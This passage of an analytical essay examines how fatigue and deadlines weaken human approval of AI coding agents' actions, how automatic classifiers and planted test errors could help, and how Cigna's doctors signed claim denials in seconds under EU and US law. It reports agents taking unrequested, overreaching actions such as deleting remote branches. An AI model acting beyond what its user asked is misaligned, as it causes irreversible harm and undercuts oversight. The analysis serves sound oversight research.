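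Approval fatigue is a natural explanation for this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If it appeared after a set number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the ones who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start. Showing the command after a randomly chosen number of prompts would rule out that possibility.

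Approval fatigue can set in without time pressure. A developer with a free afternoon can still stop reading after the fiftieth harmless request. With a heavy workload, every slow decision also holds up other work, as it did for the workers with a line of customers, and a deadline can cut short a check that someone wanted to make. Giving people more time helps those who would check if they could, but does little for someone who has stopped reading the requests.

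The evidence that deadlines affect how people approve agents' actions is self-reported. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything", and another said they often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. About a third of the survey respondents who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. Some of the 12 people Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* also described checking less when they were busy.

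Rushing would do less harm if people concentrated on the most dangerous actions, and 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Anthropic's testers also approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

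An experiment could separate the effect of deadlines from that of fatigue by varying both the time allowed for each prompt and the number of safe prompts before a dangerous one. If deadlines matter by themselves, people should approve dangerous commands more often under a short time limit, even at the start of a session.

### The ceiling on accepted errors

When people block only 17% of dangerous commands, 83% get through. If they later block only 5%, 95% get through, and the number of accepted errors rises by 95/83 − 1, or about 14%. Even if they stopped reviewing altogether, it would rise by only 20%. This is a ceiling effect, because people were already missing most of the dangerous commands at the start.

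If total damage doubles while the share of dangerous commands that people approve rises from 83% to 95%, the higher approval rate explains little of the increase. The agent must be proposing a larger number of dangerous commands, or the ones people approve must be more harmful on average, or both. The product of these two factors must have grown by about 75%.

The table shows how far accepted errors could rise if all review stopped. This ceiling is much higher when people or machines catch more errors to begin with.

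| Reviewer | Dangerous or unrequested actions that get through | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 83% | 20% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 86% | 16% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 40% | 148% |
| Anthropic's classifier, on the testers' commands | 11% | 808% |

An increase of 12 percentage points in the miss rate would be a minor change for Anthropic's testers, but it would more than double the classifier's misses. An organisation needs to know how often its reviewers already miss problems before it can judge how much harm a decline in attention will do.

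The ceiling also limits how much an organisation can gain by keeping poor reviewers alert. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands early in a session that would each do 100 units of damage, and ten near the end, when it starts to deploy its work, that would each do 1,000. If reviewers approve 83% of the early commands and 95% of the late ones, the expected damage is 10,330 units. Preventing the decline in attention would reduce this by 12%, to 9,130. Halving the damage a late command can do, perhaps with backups or narrower permissions, would reduce the expected damage by 46% even if reviewers became just as tired.

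Neither Anthropic's test nor the code-review study shows whether tired or busy reviewers let through more harmful mistakes. Anthropic reports only totals for commands that were all clearly dangerous, and Yu and colleagues recorded approvals and comments, not bugs or damage.

Anthropic graded harm in a separate analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026. A model scored each session's harm from 0, for easily reversed effects, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. It also scored how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Actions that scored at least 7 and the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

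These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. Suppose the systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 5 in 1,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 12 of every 100,000 automatic ones, which would reverse the ranking. Users also choose which mode to work in, and may choose differently for risky projects. The analysis compares people with a classifier, so it doesn't show how hurrying affects people's decisions.

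### Automatic checks for routine actions

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, has introduced a similar system. Writing for Cursor, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason, which is that people stop reading prompts carefully after they have seen enough of them.

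Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because users can review and reverse them later. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

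In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to show why asking people to review fewer actions could make oversight safer. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable on the 45th review. Turan applied this model to 125 mostly difficult actions. When the reviewer had to judge all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated guard sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest, 42% got through.

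The benefit follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan presents it as a reason to test real people. Every dangerous action also counts equally in the percentages, however harmful it is.

In Anthropic's test, the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so the classifier's misses would have to be nearly eight times as harmful on average to do the same total damage. If the classifier is instead compared with a careful reviewer who lets through 20% of dangerous commands, its misses would have to be less than twice as harmful. The case for replacing human reviewers therefore depends heavily on how well they review commands.

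The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic describes the switch as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. It still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems, the systems that customers use.

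### Leaving plans and irreversible actions to people

If software handles the routine prompts, people can spend their time reviewing the agent's plans and irreversible actions. Many developers would welcome this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

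Approving a plan is not enough, because the plan may leave out the dangerous detail. Anthropic describes an agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user could sensibly approve the plan but reject the command, so irreversible steps need their own prompt. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action.

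Yan's experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people review more carefully when they receive fewer prompts. For 44 participants, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten for them to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who had to judge all 18. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data freely, never, or only after asking each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

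Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to set in, so the experiment can't show what would happen after several hundred. But it suggests that organisations should test whether their reviewers use the attention they save.

Yan also proposes letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. This would save people from answering routine prompts, but anyone who ran out of time would approve the action by default. For an irreversible action, it would be safer to treat a missed deadline as a rejection.

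*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who hand over more of the work lose the skills and awareness that oversight requires. They may then be least prepared when a serious decision reaches them. Some evidence suggests that occasional reviewers would struggle. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the available checks, and they remained highly confident. A better display may not solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

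Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving reviewers regular breaks, rotating them between tasks, and letting them review related actions together. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. An organisation could vary the severity of these errors and place them at random in quiet and busy periods to find out whether its reviewers approve more errors, or more harmful ones, when they are rushed.

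## Insurance claims reviewed in seconds, and the law on human oversight

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals to pay for tests and treatments without opening the patient's file, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. They reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Patients sued, and the case depends partly on whether such a signature counts as a doctor's decision.

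### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a bill arrives after treatment, software compares its procedure code with its diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if they match; otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, to be denied. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches, and one said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

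PxDx is a matching algorithm that uses a fixed rule to compare codes and sort bills. It does not use machine learning or predict anything about the patient. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but it is one in the ordinary sense of the word.

ProPublica took its figures from internal company documents, which recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of doctors' time. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had worked about 320 hours, full time for two months, on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

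The average doesn't show how the doctors divided their time. Fifty claims at 1.2 seconds each take a minute, and a doctor could spend that minute on one doubtful claim and ignore the other 49. The former employee's figure of ten seconds for fifty claims works out at 0.2 seconds each, so the two accounts don't quite agree, but a doctor couldn't read every file at either speed.

Cigna disputes much of this. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the Cigna Group says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials are less than 1% of all claims. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another. They wrote that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage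 policy and other basic information before approving a denial, which could be true even if the directors never opened a patient's records.

The 94% is the share of claims the software approved, so it doesn't show how often doctors disagreed with the software. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna reports how often that happened. If the doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, they can't have disagreed often.

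The case is therefore evidence of nominal review, in which a person signs but examines almost nothing. It doesn't measure the effect of time pressure, because nobody compared these doctors with others who had longer. Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases, which may have hurried them. But two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender, and more time with a pair of codes would have told a doctor little about whether the patient needed the test. The directors also recorded no judgement of their own before signing, so nobody can count wrong deferrals per opportunity.

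### Large bills, small bills and appeals

If doctors already sign nearly every denial, hurrying them further can't add many wrong denials. The harm then depends on which claims the software flags, how badly each wrong denial affects the patient, and how many of the mistakes someone later corrects.

In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can help detect nerve damage. It added the test to the PxDx list after officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Adding a test to the list could therefore increase denials by thousands without any doctor becoming more hurried or less careful.

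The dollar amount of a denied claim does not fully measure how serious the denial is. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary and noted that he risked a bone fracture without supplements. Cigna eventually paid for the test.

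Van Terheyden had already had the test, so the mistake took up his time and, for a while, left him out of pocket. Cigna stresses that PxDx reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. But a patient who skips the next test for fear of another bill could lose much more than $350. Cigna also says that doctors in its network should not bill patients for these denials, in which case the doctor's practice bears the loss.

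Appeals limit the harm only if people make them. Cigna estimated in one internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 1,000 patients each lost $350 to a wrong denial, and 5% of them appealed and won, they would recover $17,500 of the $350,000. A later ProPublica article reports that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, the 1,000 patients would recover $56,000. But patients still waiting for treatment have more reason to appeal than those already treated, so the Medicare figures are a poor guide to PxDx. They also don't show that 80% of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

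Appeals reduce severity most when people contest their largest losses. Suppose 900 wrong denials cost $200 each and 100 cost $2,000 each. If appeals correct 2% of the small ones and half of the large ones, they fix 68 of the 1,000 mistakes and recover 27% of the money. The average loss among the remaining mistakes falls from $380 to about $297. PxDx is mostly used for tests that cost a few hundred dollars, and many people will pay that themselves rather than spend months on an appeal.

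A doctor's office can also correct a diagnosis code and resubmit the bill, which Cigna says it then pays automatically. This is quicker than an appeal, but it helps only when the right code is on Cigna's list.

### What a court made of 1.2 seconds

The patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead. Cigna's plans require a medical director to decide whether care is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors used it. The court rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

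California law also allows only a qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The court reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients allege, can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, however, the judge had to take the patients' main allegations as true. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their remaining claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills.

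No court has yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask to represent everyone affected on October 29, 2026, and that written arguments continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may eventually show how long the directors spent on each claim.

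### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The California law specifies who must decide, but not how long the decision should take. The EU's AI Act covers human oversight in more detail. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

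The organisation that carries out the oversight is usually not the system's provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. The deployer therefore decides how many cases a reviewer gets each day, even if the provider has added an on-screen warning about automation bias.

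Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this division of duties in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. Even if it is enforced, the duty may not achieve much, because awareness only partly protected Skitka's students from wrong instructions.

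Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person accepts 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 16% of them. If both are rushed and miss the same details, both could accept close to 40%.

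These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

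Even then, Article 14 might not cover a European version of PxDx. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. In health insurance, the high-risk category covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices, which is not the same as checking bills.

### Meaningful review in data-protection law

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning human oversight draw on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee simply sign each decision, so regulators have already had to explain when a person's involvement counts.

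Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by adding a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, asks for much the same in its guidance on AI, and adds that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation. It also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. British legislation passed in 2025 makes "meaningful human involvement" the legal test.

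The British warning is useful because it considers both how often reviewers agree with the system, which proves little alone, and whether there is evidence that they assessed its output. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's medical directors would probably fail either regulator's test, because they had the authority to refuse a denial but didn't look at the relevant data.

Neither the AI Act's oversight articles nor these guidelines set a minimum review time, limit workload, or require reviewers to be tested with known errors. The California ruling suggests that 1.2 seconds is too short but doesn't indicate how long would be enough.

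### Whether the law should set a minimum time

A rule on time or workload would be easy to check. An inspector wouldn't have to judge any medical decisions to see from the number of claims that one doctor can't have examined 121,000 files in two months. There is also some evidence that more time helps, as it did with the planted mistakes in Rastogi's first experiment.

Such a rule could also change which claims an insurer contests. At five minutes each, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which is why Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. Under the rule, it might go back to paying them. Patients would then face fewer wrong denials even if doctors got no better at spotting them, though Cigna would also pay for more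 unnecessary tests.

A limit on cases per day is probably better than a minimum time per case because reviewers could still spend longer on cases where a mistake would do more harm.

The main objection to a minimum review time is that reviewers may simply wait for the timer to run out and then click, without scrutinizing the case any more closely. On GitHub, longer reviews of agents' code were associated with more approvals. In Manzey's study, eleven of the people misled by a faulty automated aid had opened every reading they needed to check it. The doctor who handled van Terheyden's first appeal cited his records and still upheld the denial. A minimum time also doesn't help a reviewer who sees only two codes.

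Regulators could test the review itself by requiring insurers to add invented claims, wrongly marked for denial, to the batches. Insurers would report how many the doctors catch, with separate figures for cheap tests and medically important ones. If a doctor signed 98 of 100 such denials, the time spent on each would hardly matter. The exercise would be fair only if the doctors could see the evidence that exposes the mistake, so the rule would also have to give them access to the patient's file. A workload limit would still be a useful backstop, because it would rule out the most implausible caseloads before any testing.
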